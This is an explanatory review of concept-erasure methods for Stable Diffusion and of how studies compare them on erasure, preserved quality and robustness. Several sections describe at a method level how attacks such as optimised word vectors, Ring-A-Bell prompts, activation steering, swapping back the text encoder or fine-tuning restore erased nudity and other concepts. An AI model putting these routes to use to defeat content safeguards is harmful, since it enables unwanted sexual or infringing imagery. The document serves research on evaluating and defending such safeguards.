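# Comparing concept-erasure methods for text-to-image models under several adversarial attacks

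## What concept erasure does and what a comparison of methods tests

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image model, or the procedure that samples images from it, so that the model stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style, a cartoon character or a truck. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights anyone can download. Some papers call the task unlearning, but the term fits only loosely. Machine unlearning normally means making a model behave as if it had never seen particular training examples. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that nobody can list the examples that teach a model nudity or an artist's style, because the model learns these from a large and unknown part of its training images.

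New concept-erasure methods appear often, usually with a table in which they outperform earlier ones. How much such a table establishes depends on how text-to-image models work and on what each method was tested on.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation, because training the strongest models on raw pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns latents back into images. The heavy computation happens on the latents.

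The text encoder first converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The sampler then draws a latent of pure random noise. The random seed determines the noise, so the same prompt yields a different image for each seed. The denoiser, the large network at the centre of the system, takes in the noisy latent and the text vectors and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler subtracts some of that predicted noise. After a few dozen rounds of this, the latent is clean, and the decoder turns it into the picture.

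The text reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent, one for each position in the image. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors through two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each position compares its query with every token's key and receives a mix of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. For a prompt with a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* (2023) shows that the weights for each word concentrate on the part of the picture where that animal appears. By contrast, Gandikota and colleagues found that the denoiser's other layers contribute the features of a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

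One more piece of arithmetic matters for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed combining two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)].$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the image, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 moves it further than the denoiser would by itself. Reversing the sign in front of the brackets moves the image away from the concept, and several erasure methods do little more than this.

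### Where erasure can intervene

Erasure methods can change three parts of this pipeline: the text encoder, the denoiser's weights and the sampling procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into three families by how they make the change.

Fine-tuning methods train some of the weights by gradient descent. A common approach trains the denoiser until its prediction for "Van Gogh" matches the original model's prediction for a more generic term such as "artist". Another trains the denoiser towards the reversed-guidance prediction just described, which builds the push away from the concept into the weights.

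Closed-form methods skip the training loop and solve a least-squares problem, usually for the cross-attention matrices:

$$\min_{W}\ \|W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0 c_{\text{replace}}\|^2.$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix, and the two $c$ terms are the text vectors of the target concept and its replacement. The solution maps "Van Gogh" to the keys and values of a harmless word, and extra terms preserve other concepts.

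Inference-time methods alter the guidance formula or edit the text vectors during sampling, without changing the model's weights. Kim and Qi also include systems in which a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it.

Editing the text encoder is appealing because it can be separated from the rest of the model. Kim and Qi note that an edited encoder can be moved to another image model that relies on the same encoder, and *TEA* (2026) edits only the encoder. But the same separability lets anyone who has the model's files put the original encoder back.

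The grouping of methods into families is also a little dated. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) lists methods that prune individual neurons, methods that add small adapter modules, and extensions to autoregressive generators and single-stream transformers. These transformers process text and image tokens in one stream, so they have no separate cross-attention matrix to edit.

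### Why not filter or retrain?

Researchers erase concepts because text-to-image models trained on images scraped from the web can produce sexual and violent pictures, imitate working artists and draw copyrighted characters. Two older remedies exist, but both have problems.

A filter can check each finished image. The first Stable Diffusion release included one, but users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. Developers can instead remove the offending images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This was done for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and it took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. They ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, through the older version 1.4 and through 2.0. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older model and 417 from the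 retrained one, a reduction of a little under half. Users also complained that image quality had suffered. It is hard to say whether the filtering caused this, because nobody repeats a training run of that size to check. Gandikota and colleagues' own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only 1,000 small training steps and a short text description of the concept.

### Two demands, each trivial alone

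An erasure method has to stop the model from generating a target concept, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style, while preserving the model's other abilities. A comparison has to measure both, because a model that outputs noise for every prompt would score perfectly on erasure, and the unmodified model would score perfectly on preservation. Real methods fall between these two extremes.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and ran image classifiers on the results. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the target less likely, left the target recognisable in 0.6% of images, but the classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of the images meant to show them. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form method, scored 4.4% and 75.0%.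 It is not obvious which of the two did better, because gradient ascent was about four percentage points better at removing the target but almost 23 points worse at preserving unrelated concepts.

It also isn't always clear what "the rest" should include. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also weaken Edvard Munch's, and they don't have an answer. Scoring neighbouring concepts requires assuming an answer, even if the assumption is left unstated.

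### Why robustness became a third demand

In March 2023, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method, ESD, removes a concept permanently, so that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Pham, Marshall and colleagues refuted this claim later that year in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested seven erasure methods, including ESD, by searching for an input that would make each erased model generate the concept again. They allowed the attacker a few example images of the concept but no changes to the model's weights. The attack optimises a new word vector until the erased model can use it to reproduce the examples.

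The attack with an optimised vector worked on all seven erasure methods. For ten object classes, a classifier recognised the object in 0.2% of the images that ESD models produced from its ordinary name. With the optimised vector, this rose to 60.1%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. Recovery was uneven, and with one method, churches and English springer spaniels stayed at zero even under attack.

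The optimised vector might carry the concept in from the example images, in which case we would learn nothing about the erased model from the attack. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. They found that the same technique worked significantly worse on a digit the model had never seen. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the technique could still have worked sometimes on the unseen digit, and small models of handwritten digits are very different from Stable Diffusion.

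Researchers then developed methods that use attacks during training, and later developed attacks aimed at those methods. They also found a tradeoff between robustness and preservation. *TEA* reports that every method in its comparison with a better image-quality score than its own method had an average attack success rate above 30%. *TEA* is promoting one of the methods it compares, but Lu and colleagues, who were not proposing a new erasure method, saw the same tradeoff.

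### Suppression and removal

Pham and colleagues suspected that the methods were filtering inputs, which stopped a word from triggering a concept but left the model able to draw it. Newer work is mostly consistent with this. *TINA+* (2026) describes most erasure methods as breaking the mapping from text to image while leaving the visual knowledge in place. A method that targets a keyword may suppress even less, because it can miss other ways of asking for the same thing. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) aims to fix this weakness.

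Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the erased model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input. Their results under attack with an optimised word vector fall into two groups. The target came back in 71.2% of images after UCE, but in only 6.3% after STEREO, an adversarially trained method, and 0.6% after gradient ascent.

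STEREO's low rate on the first probe suggests that it removed the concepts. Lu and colleagues then had the original model run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and passed the partly denoised latent to the erased model. STEREO's rate rose to 21.2%, while gradient ascent's stayed at 3.2%. A partly denoised image of a church already contains much of the church's structure, so completing it is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than generating a church from noise. Still, the verdict on STEREO depends on the probe. Gradient ascent looks most like genuine removal on these two probes, but it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

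In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in the original model's internal activations associated with a concept, then added it to the erased model's activations during generation. After a UCE edit, this made cats reappear in 76% of test cases, while random directions of the same size never did. Monet's style did not return after any of the six erasure methods. Shi and colleagues caution that the direction carries information from the original model, which the erased model may be using to generate the cats. They also note that a failure to restore a concept shows only that this direction did not work at this strength.

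A successful attack proves that some input still makes the model generate the erased concept, but an attack can fail either because the model has lost the ability or because the search was too weak. A low attack score therefore cannot prove that the concept was removed. For many purposes, suppressing the concept would be enough, provided that people who want it back cannot get around the suppression.

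### Who the attacker is

A white-box attack uses the weights or gradients of the erased model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights, but can send prompts and look at the resulting images, or prepare inputs on a different model and hope they also work on the erased one. The second approach is realistic because the original model is often public. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) simulates it by optimising a word vector on the ordinary Stable Diffusion and feeding it to the erased version.

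Papers do not apply the labels "white-box" and "black-box" consistently. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) classifies as black-box Ring-A-Bell, an attack that builds prompts without using the erased model's denoiser. *TEA* lists both Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion as white-box attacks. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) assigns MMA-Diffusion to a "static adversary" who knows nothing about the deployed model. A "white-box" column can therefore contain attacks of very different strength.

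Which kind of access matters depends on how people use the model. In a hosted service, the company keeps the weights, and an attacker can submit only text and perhaps images. Black-box attacks represent this situation fairly well, and inference-time methods are a reasonable defence because the customer cannot switch them off. If the weights are downloadable, the attacker has full access to the model and can delete an inference-time method from the sampling code. Kim and Qi call access to the denoiser rare in real-world scenarios, which is right for hosted services but wrong for downloadable models.

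Someone who has downloaded the weights can also retrain the model. Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify the weights, because fine-tuning on enough example images would trivially restore the concept, but nothing prevents this once the weights are released. The usual white-box attacker, who can read every weight but changes none, therefore does not exactly match the attacker faced by either an open-weight release or a hosted service. White-box attacks are still worth running because they search more thoroughly than a customer could and can expose weaknesses that a black-box test may miss, but their success rates do not directly measure the risk of either kind of release.

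### The comparison pipeline

A comparison of erasure methods has seven stages. The researchers choose an original model and apply each erasure method to it. They assemble inputs, which include ordinary prompts for the target concept, attacks, and prompts for things the model should still generate. They then generate images and use a detector, either a classifier or a vision-language model, to check each one for the target. They use the results to calculate scores, chiefly the attack success rate (the share of attacked test cases in which the detector finds the target) and measures of utility (how well the model still generates everything else). Finally, they rank the methods by their scores. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* is a typical recent example, with direct prompts, three attacks, paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and a harmless prompt for a photo of a person. A choice at any stage can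 change the outcome. When Weng and colleagues used ordinary prompts, the target appeared in 26.5% of images from ESD and 15.0% from Receler, an adversarially trained method. When they changed only the inputs, to Ring-A-Bell's prompts, the figures became 66.7% and 14.8%.

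## Choosing the base model, the baselines and their settings

The choice of model, methods and settings can determine much of a comparison's outcome. Most papers draw their baselines from the same small set. These baselines change different parts of the model, which explains much of how they behave under attack.

### How the main baselines work

ESD trains the denoiser against a frozen copy of the original model. With $\epsilon_0$ for the frozen copy, $c$ for the target's name and $\eta$ for the strength of the push, training minimises

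$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \big(\epsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing)]\big)\big\|^2.$$

The trained denoiser therefore makes the reversed-guidance prediction by itself whenever it meets the target's name.

For UCE's closed-form edit, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), give the full objective, with one term for the list $E$ of concepts to erase and another for a list $P$ of concepts to preserve:

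$$\min_W \sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - W_0c_i^{*}\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2.$$

Here $c_i^{*}$ is the text vector of the replacement, which can be the empty prompt. The solution can be rearranged to show what the edit does to an arbitrary text vector $x$:

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{i\in E} W_0(c_i^{*}-c_i)\;c_i^{T}M^{-1}x, \qquad M=\sum_{k\in E\cup P}c_kc_k^{T}.$$

The number $c_i^{T}M^{-1}x$ measures how much $x$ resembles an erased word, after correcting for everything else on the two lists. When it is near zero, the edit barely changes the output for $x$. A prompt that evokes nudity in words unlike the erased ones can therefore evade the erasure, so the choice of target words is unusually important for UCE.

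MACE first applies a closed-form edit that removes traces of the target from words that often appear beside it. It then finds the region of each training image that shows the target and trains small add-on matrices, known as LoRA modules, to suppress the attention between the target's name and that region.

Three baselines use attacks during training. Receler trains a small adapter with ESD's objective against a prompt learned to restore the concept, and uses a mask to confine the change to the relevant part of the image. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. It alternates between searching for a small change to the prompt that restores the concept in the current model and updating the encoder to resist that prompt, with a penalty for damage on a set of harmless prompts. STEREO first alternates between erasing and attacking to collect word vectors that restore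 the concept. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once against the whole collection.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works at inference time by adding a term to the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) - \mu\,(\epsilon(z_t,s)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing))].$$

The text $s$ describes the unwanted content. SLD computes the weight $\mu$ separately for each number in the latent and sets it to zero where the prompt is not moving the latent towards $s$. Its stronger settings raise the weight, apply it to more of the latent and start applying it earlier in sampling.

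SAFREE, a more recent inference-time method, works mainly on the text. It finds the subspace spanned by the text vectors of a list of unsafe phrases. If the vector of a token in the user's prompt lies close to that subspace, SAFREE removes the vector's component within the subspace. It also adjusts how many denoising steps use the filtered prompt, so that filtering has little effect on harmless prompts.

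### Which methods belong in the comparison

The original model has to be in the table, because an attack that fails on an erased model may also fail on the original. Ring-A-Bell, for example, searches for prompts whose text vectors resemble the target concept. Moon and colleagues found Buzz Lightyear in 86.9% of the original model's images from ordinary prompts, but in only 4.2% of its images from Ring-A-Bell prompts. The UCE model's 0.7% under the same attack is therefore weak evidence of robust erasure, because the original model's rate was already low.

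A plain negative prompt is another useful baseline, and it is easy to run because most image-generation software already has a box for typing in unwanted words. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each method reduced the number of NSFW ("not safe for work") images, meaning those with nudity, violence or horror, relative to the original model. On ordinary prompts, the negative prompt achieved a 71.7% reduction, compared with 70.6% for AdvUnlearn and 26.1% for UCE. Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, however, it reduced nudity by only 6.0%. A method that cannot beat a negative prompt on ordinary prompts therefore needs to be more robust to attacks to be worth using.

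The families also differ in which categories they erase well. In Moon and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, UCE left celebrities recognisable in 0.1% of images, the best result of seven methods, but its rate of 60.3% on NSFW content was the worst. Testing only one of these categories would therefore rank UCE either first or last.

Including an adversarially trained baseline matters most when a paper claims robustness. ESD and UCE were not designed to withstand attacks that search for new inputs, so outperforming them under attack is weak evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues include AdvUnlearn, and Moon and colleagues include Receler. Neither comparison includes both methods, and neither includes STEREO, so they don't show which adversarially trained method is the strongest.

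### The settings that decide the outcome

The name of a method does not fully specify the model it produces, so a table that lists only "ESD" is incomplete. The ESD-x variant trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the remaining layers. When Chen and colleagues attacked models with nudity erased, ESD-u had reduced nudity by 44.3% and ESD-x by 10.9%. For violence the order reversed, with reductions of 14.9% for ESD-u and 18.4% for ESD-x.

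The words that define the target matter as much, and changing them can improve one method's results while worsening another's. Chen and colleagues erased nudity using either the single word "nudity" or four words (nudity, sex, seductive and genitalia). On the I2P prompts, the longer list raised UCE's reduction from 48.6% to 64.6% but lowered AdvUnlearn's from 81.6% to 72.1% and ESD-u's from 72.1% to 64.0%. This eliminated ESD-u's 23.5-point lead over UCE. Chen and colleagues describe performance under the two lists as comparable, which seems inconsistent with UCE's 16-point change. Even when every method is given the same words, the choice of list favours some methods over others.

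For erasure methods that train on images, the number of images can change which method performs best. Chen and colleagues trained four such methods on 20, 200 and 1,000 images. SalUn, which finds the weights most responsive to unsafe images and retrains them, reduced nudity on I2P by 24.8%, 80.9% and 97.1% respectively, while MACE's reduction stayed at about 65%. But the extra images worsened SalUn's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 17.9 to 23.7. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

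A longer training run or a larger guidance strength $\eta$ pushes the model further from the target concept, and usually further from the original model too. The right stopping point can vary with the concept. When Moon and colleagues ran Ablating Concepts (AC), which trains the model to treat the target's name as a more generic term, they increased the training steps and the learning rate for celebrities. AC left celebrities in 2.2% of images, compared with 41.3% for artists' styles. The extra training may have helped, but it cannot be the only reason for the difference, because every method in that benchmark did well on celebrities.

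### SLD as a curve of trade-offs

SLD's published settings differ only in how strongly they intervene, so comparing them shows how strength affects a result. The figures below come from Chen and colleagues and describe models or settings that target nudity alone. The first two columns of numbers give the reduction in nude images relative to the original model. ImageReward is a learned estimate of how well people would judge an image to fit its prompt, and higher scores are better. Both utility scores use harmless prompts.

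| Method | Reduction on I2P | Reduction under Ring-A-Bell | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Medium | 67.2% | 3.0% | 19.98 | 0.10 |
| SLD-Strong | 91.0% | 51.5% | 20.89 | 0.05 |
| SLD-Max | 97.0% | 93.9% | 23.35 | −0.04 |
| UCE | 64.6% | 49.5% | 18.85 | 0.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.1% | 92.1% | 20.73 | −0.48 |
| MACE | 65.1% | 91.9% | 21.20 | −0.69 |

SLD's robustness to Ring-A-Bell ranges from 3% to 94% depending on the setting, so testing one setting can't show how robust SLD is in general. SLD-Medium offers almost no protection against this attack, while SLD-Max does slightly better than adversarial training. Evaluations should therefore report the curve of robustness against loss of utility across SLD's settings.

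AdvUnlearn and MACE also have curves, but the table shows only one point for each, chosen in its original paper to suit that paper's concepts and metrics. A stronger UCE edit or a gentler AdvUnlearn run might change the order of the methods, and single points aren't enough to tell whether it would.

### Defaults, equal budgets and equal utility

Researchers usually run every baseline with its published settings. This requires no extra tuning, is easy to reproduce, and gives the people running the comparison less room to handicap a rival. But published settings suit the task they were tuned for. When ESD-u was used to erase all three NSFW themes at once, its recommended settings reduced NSFW images by only 5.4% across Chen and colleagues' ordinary prompts. They attribute such poor results to hyperparameters that depend on the concept. A new method tuned on the comparison task will tend to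 beat such a baseline even if its underlying idea is no better.

Using default settings still leaves some choices to make. Moon and colleagues kept most of the original settings, but they had to pick replacement concepts for cartoon characters, retune AC for celebrities and train MACE with two different lists of NSFW words.

An equal tuning budget is fairer. Each method gets the same number of trials, the same validation prompts and the same rule for choosing the best trial. The validation prompts and attacks must be separate from the test set, or the tuning will simply fit the test. The difficulty is deciding what "equal" means when the methods differ so much in cost. Moon and colleagues timed each one on a single A6000 graphics card, including the preparation of training data:

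| Method | Minutes per erased model, averaged over categories |
|---|---|
| SLD | 0 |
| UCE | 0.1 |
| AC | 37.3 |
| Receler | 100 |
| ESD | 106 |
| MACE | 140.3 |
| Selective Amnesia (SA) | 29,980 |

SA, which penalises changes to weights that matter for other concepts, needs about three weeks per model. Twenty trials would take more than a year, compared with two minutes for UCE, so giving every method the same number of trials is impractical. Equal computing time would let UCE try hundreds of thousands of settings while SA finished one. A reasonable compromise is to fix the number of trials for all methods fast enough to complete them, report the computing time, and mark the exceptions.

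The reported times also depend on what they include. Chen and colleagues list one minute for MACE, while Moon and colleagues list more than two hours, probably because only the latter count the preparation of training data. Chen and colleagues' figure for AdvUnlearn is about ten hours on a faster A100 card, by far the longest of the methods they list. SLD's listed time of zero slightly understates its computation, because it needs three denoiser predictions per step for every image, where ordinary guidance needs two.

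Tuning every method to equal utility answers the more useful question of how robust each method is when we accept only a given amount of damage. The answer depends on the utility metric, as the SLD table shows. AdvUnlearn and SLD-Strong have nearly the same FID, and at that level AdvUnlearn is much more robust (92% against 51%). On ImageReward, however, even SLD-Max scores far above AdvUnlearn while matching its robustness. A paper that matches methods on one utility metric should therefore report the others too. Some methods also can't be adjusted finely enough to reach a chosen utility level exactly. For these, plotting the few available points against the other methods' curves is more honest than forcing a match.

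Whichever rule a comparison follows, researchers should check that each baseline ran properly. In Moon and colleagues' results, Receler's FID is between 13 and 15 for eight cartoon characters, but 26.27 for SpongeBob and 25.46 for Stitch. SA's values for those two characters are 26.29 and 25.44, and the two methods' ImageReward scores also agree to within 0.001, although their erasure scores are very different. Most likely, SA's harmless-prompt images ended up in Receler's results. Without those two characters, Receler's average FID for cartoon characters would fall from 16.3 to about 13.9, moving it from sixth to third among the seven methods.

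### Why three tests of UCE disagree

At least three published tests have measured UCE under Ring-A-Bell prompts. They have little in common beyond the names of the method and the attack, and their results appear to conflict. Moon and colleagues detected NSFW content in 78.0% of UCE's images, against 79.6% for the original model, so the edit had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues report a 49.45% reduction in nudity. The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, maintained by the open-source benchmarking project Eval-Learn, lists an attack success rate of 0.10 for UCE, which looks close to safe.

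| | Moon and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Eval-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts scored | Nudity, disturbing and violent content | Nudity | Not stated |
| What the edit erased | All three at once | Nudity, through four words | Not stated |
| Detector | Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images | A visual question-answering model | Not stated for this attack |
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Fixed separately for each method |
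| Sample | 1,000 prompts per concept | 150 prompts, ten images each | Apparently about ten prompts |
| Score | Share of images | Reduction from the original model | Attack success rate, with no original model |

We can separate some of these differences using published numbers, and the difference in scale is the easiest. Expressed as a reduction, Moon and colleagues' result is 2%, compared with 49% for Chen and colleagues. The leaderboard's 0.10 cannot be converted to a reduction because there is no score for the original model. UCE did nothing if the original model also scored 0.10 on those prompts, and halved the rate if it scored 0.20, so the leaderboard result is compatible with either of the other two.

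The mix of concepts in the score does not explain the gap either. For nudity alone, Moon and colleagues report 62.9% for UCE and 62.3% for the original model, so the edit, if anything, made the result very slightly worse.

Sample size explains part of the leaderboard's figure. Every score in its Ring-A-Bell column is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests about ten prompts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A true rate of one in three could therefore produce a score of 0.10 by chance, but a true rate of 78% would be very unlikely to. The leaderboard also does not record whether the prompts came from running the search or from a ready-made list. The software can use either, according to Eval-Learn's documentation page *asr ring a bell*.

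The Ring-A-Bell attack is probably not the cause of the disagreement between the two papers, because their results already differ on ordinary prompts. Moon and colleagues found no effect on ordinary nudity prompts, with 51.4% for UCE and 51.5% for the original model. Chen and colleagues found reductions of 61% to 81% on their four sets of ordinary prompts. The disagreement probably comes from differences between the two UCE models or the two detectors.

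Editing for several themes at once seems to explain part of the gap between the two papers' UCE results. Both papers ran I2P prompts through a UCE model edited for three themes and counted NSFW images of any kind. In this test, Chen and colleagues' reduction shrinks to 23% and Moon and colleagues' figures amount to a 5% increase, so the gap is 28 points, compared with 50 on Ring-A-Bell's prompts. Because the prompts differ, the 22-point difference is not a precise measure of the effect. It is still plausible that editing for more themes weakens UCE, since UCE has to fit one matrix to every listed word, and Chen and colleagues' UCE edit for horror alone barely worked.

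The rest comes down to the detector, the exact target words and the base model, and the published numbers are not enough to separate their effects. Q16 can register erasure, since under the same detector Receler cut nudity on ordinary prompts from 51.5% to 16.3%, but it could still be flagging UCE's images for something other than nudity. Under Ring-A-Bell, SLD-Medium reduced nudity by 56% in Moon and colleagues' test and by 3% in Chen and colleagues', so SLD-Medium and UCE rank in opposite orders in the two papers. A stricter detector or harder prompts alone should have hurt both methods, so the reversal suggests that some settings affect each method differently. Moon and colleagues gave SLD its original full list of unsafe terms, while Chen and colleagues gave it nudity words.

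A UCE edit takes seconds to minutes, so one group could settle this with little compute by making both versions of the edit on both base models and running both detectors on all the images. Until someone does, none of the three numbers should be quoted as UCE's robustness to Ring-A-Bell.

### Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and newer models

Researchers have good reasons to keep using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. The weights are small and public, most baselines have working code for them, and new results can be compared with earlier ones. The two versions share an architecture and a text encoder, so an edit designed for one runs on the other. Their training differed, however, so a careful comparison applies every method to the same version. Eval-Learn advertises a "common Stable Diffusion base", but according to its documentation, each technique has its own fixed base model, so differences between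 rows of its leaderboard may partly reflect the starting model.

Moving to another version can change the starting rate in unexpected ways. Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered unsafe images from its training data, through the same prompts as version 1.4. It produced only 2% fewer NSFW images overall, and about 50% more violent images on one set of prompts built from templates. The 2% drop is much smaller than the near-halving of exposed body parts that Gandikota and colleagues saw in version 2.0, although they used a different detector and counted only nudity. An attack success rate measured on one version is a poor guide to another unless the results for both original models are reported beside it.

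Moving to Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX is a much larger change and undermines assumptions behind several baselines. Both replace the older denoiser with a transformer in which text and image tokens attend to each other. UCE relies on every cross-attention layer receiving the same fixed text vectors, but in these models the vectors change from layer to layer as they take in information from the image, so there is no single $c_i$ to edit. AdvUnlearn hardens the one text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but FLUX.1 has two encoders and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three, so an attacker may recover the concept through one that AdvUnlearn did not harden. SLD needs a prediction for the empty prompt, which the guidance-distilled version of FLUX.1 does not normally compute.

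Attacks designed for older models may also fail to transfer to newer ones. Ring-A-Bell optimises its prompts against CLIP, the text encoder of the older models. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also encode the prompt with T5, a language model that may represent the same odd string of words quite differently. A low attack success rate on one of these models could therefore mean either that the erasure is robust or that the attack no longer works.

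*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* reports that developers have begun to adapt erasure to newer architectures. An adapted method is in effect a new baseline with its own settings to tune. Neither Moon and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues test a model of this kind. Their rankings hold for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and there is no strong reason to expect the same order on FLUX. Anyone who claims robustness on newer models has to rerun the baselines on those models, include the original, unerased model in the results table, and rebuild the attacks for the new text encoders.

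## What tests with ordinary prompts miss

The easiest way to test an erased model is to prompt it with the target's name. A researcher runs a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" with a few dozen random seeds and counts the images in which a detector finds a dog. Most papers introducing erasure methods presented roughly this kind of evidence. For concepts outside the NSFW category, Moon and colleagues count one prompt per concept in the papers that introduced ESD and UCE, five in MACE's, ten in AC's, and fifty in those for Receler and SA. For NSFW content, all of these papers used I2P.

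A low rate on such a test supports only the claim that the model rarely draws the target when prompts are worded like those in the test. Papers usually make broader claims, which the test doesn't justify because wording matters a great deal even when nobody is attacking the model.

Results from plain-name tests also vary widely. Weng and colleagues took the ten class names from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset (airplane, automobile, bird and so on), and put each into five templates such as "a painting of" and "a photo of". They used thirty seeds per template, or 150 images per class. The target appeared in 26.5% of ESD's images. Pham and colleagues also used plain names for ten object classes and found the target in only 0.2% of ESD's images. Different classes and detectors probably explain most of the gap, but a paper could have reported either number as "ESD's erasure rate for objects".

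### The low yield of I2P

I2P's 4,703 prompts come from Lexica, a website where people share generated images and the prompts behind them. According to Chen and colleagues, I2P's compilers searched the site for 26 words and phrases related to inappropriate content, took the first 250 results for each, and removed duplicates. Many of the prompts collected this way produce harmless pictures.

Moon and colleagues make this point with the dataset's own statistics. NudeNet, a nudity detector, gave only 2.8% of I2P images a probability of nudity above 50%, and Q16 classed 37.2% as inappropriate. The 2.8% probably underestimates how much nudity I2P produces. Chen and colleagues had three people label one image per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the majority saw nudity in 15.5% of them, violence in 10.1% and horror in 20.7%. Gandikota and colleagues' detector found exposed body parts in 796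 images, or about 17%. But by any of these nudity counts, at least four out of five I2P images give no information about whether a model has forgotten nudity.

Ordinary prompts seldom produce the content being erased, which makes raw percentages misleading. A model that nobody has edited already avoids nudity on about 84% of I2P prompts by the human labels, so an erased model that avoids it on 92% has only halved the nudity, from about 16% of prompts to 8%. The low yield also leaves few images to count, a bigger problem for smaller prompt sets. Chen and colleagues generated 1,500 images from prompts based on posts on the message board 4chan. Their percentages for violence on this set are all multiples of 1/82, so the original model must have produced just 82 violent images. ESD-u appears to have made violence 16% more common on this set, a difference of only 13 images.

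More toxic prompts do not always produce more unsafe images. The 4chan prompts all score above 0.8 out of 1 on an automatic measure of toxic language, yet they had the lowest rate of unsafe images among the four NSFW sets, at 23%. Thirty template-based prompts with much milder wording had a rate of 76%. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the 4chan posts are opinions that give the model little to draw.

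### Richer prompts and other languages

Moon and colleagues created their own prompts to get around these problems. The prompts cover 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as cartoon characters, and three kinds of NSFW content. For each concept, a language model lists related attributes, such as war, murder and bloodshed for violence, then writes prompts that combine up to three of them chosen at random. The resulting prompts, about 10,000 per concept, are more like the detailed requests people type than "a photo of X" is.

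The original model produced NSFW content in 64.7% of images from these prompts, compared with 33.9% on I2P. This higher rate also changes how the erasure methods compare. The table below shows Moon and colleagues' results as reductions from the original model's rate on the same prompts.

| Method | NSFW reduction on I2P | NSFW reduction on Moon and colleagues' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | 53% | 48% |
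| Receler | 49% | 58% |
| ESD | 44% | 47% |
| AC | 25% | 32% |
| SA | 24% | 49% |
| MACE | 19% | 47% |
| UCE | −5% | 7% |

MACE is far behind ESD on I2P and level with it on the other prompts. This is probably because MACE suppresses attention to particular words, and the I2P prompts, which were scraped from a website, contain fewer of those words than prompts written to depict violence or nudity. Someone who tested only on I2P would conclude that MACE barely works. The best method also changes, from SLD on I2P to Receler on the other prompts.

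Even without any attack, no method removed more than 58% of the NSFW content. Across all four categories, the target concept still appeared in 8.6% (Receler) to 30.1% (AC) of images, compared with 64.9% for the original model. So a good share of the failures that papers attribute to attacks already appear with longer prompts.

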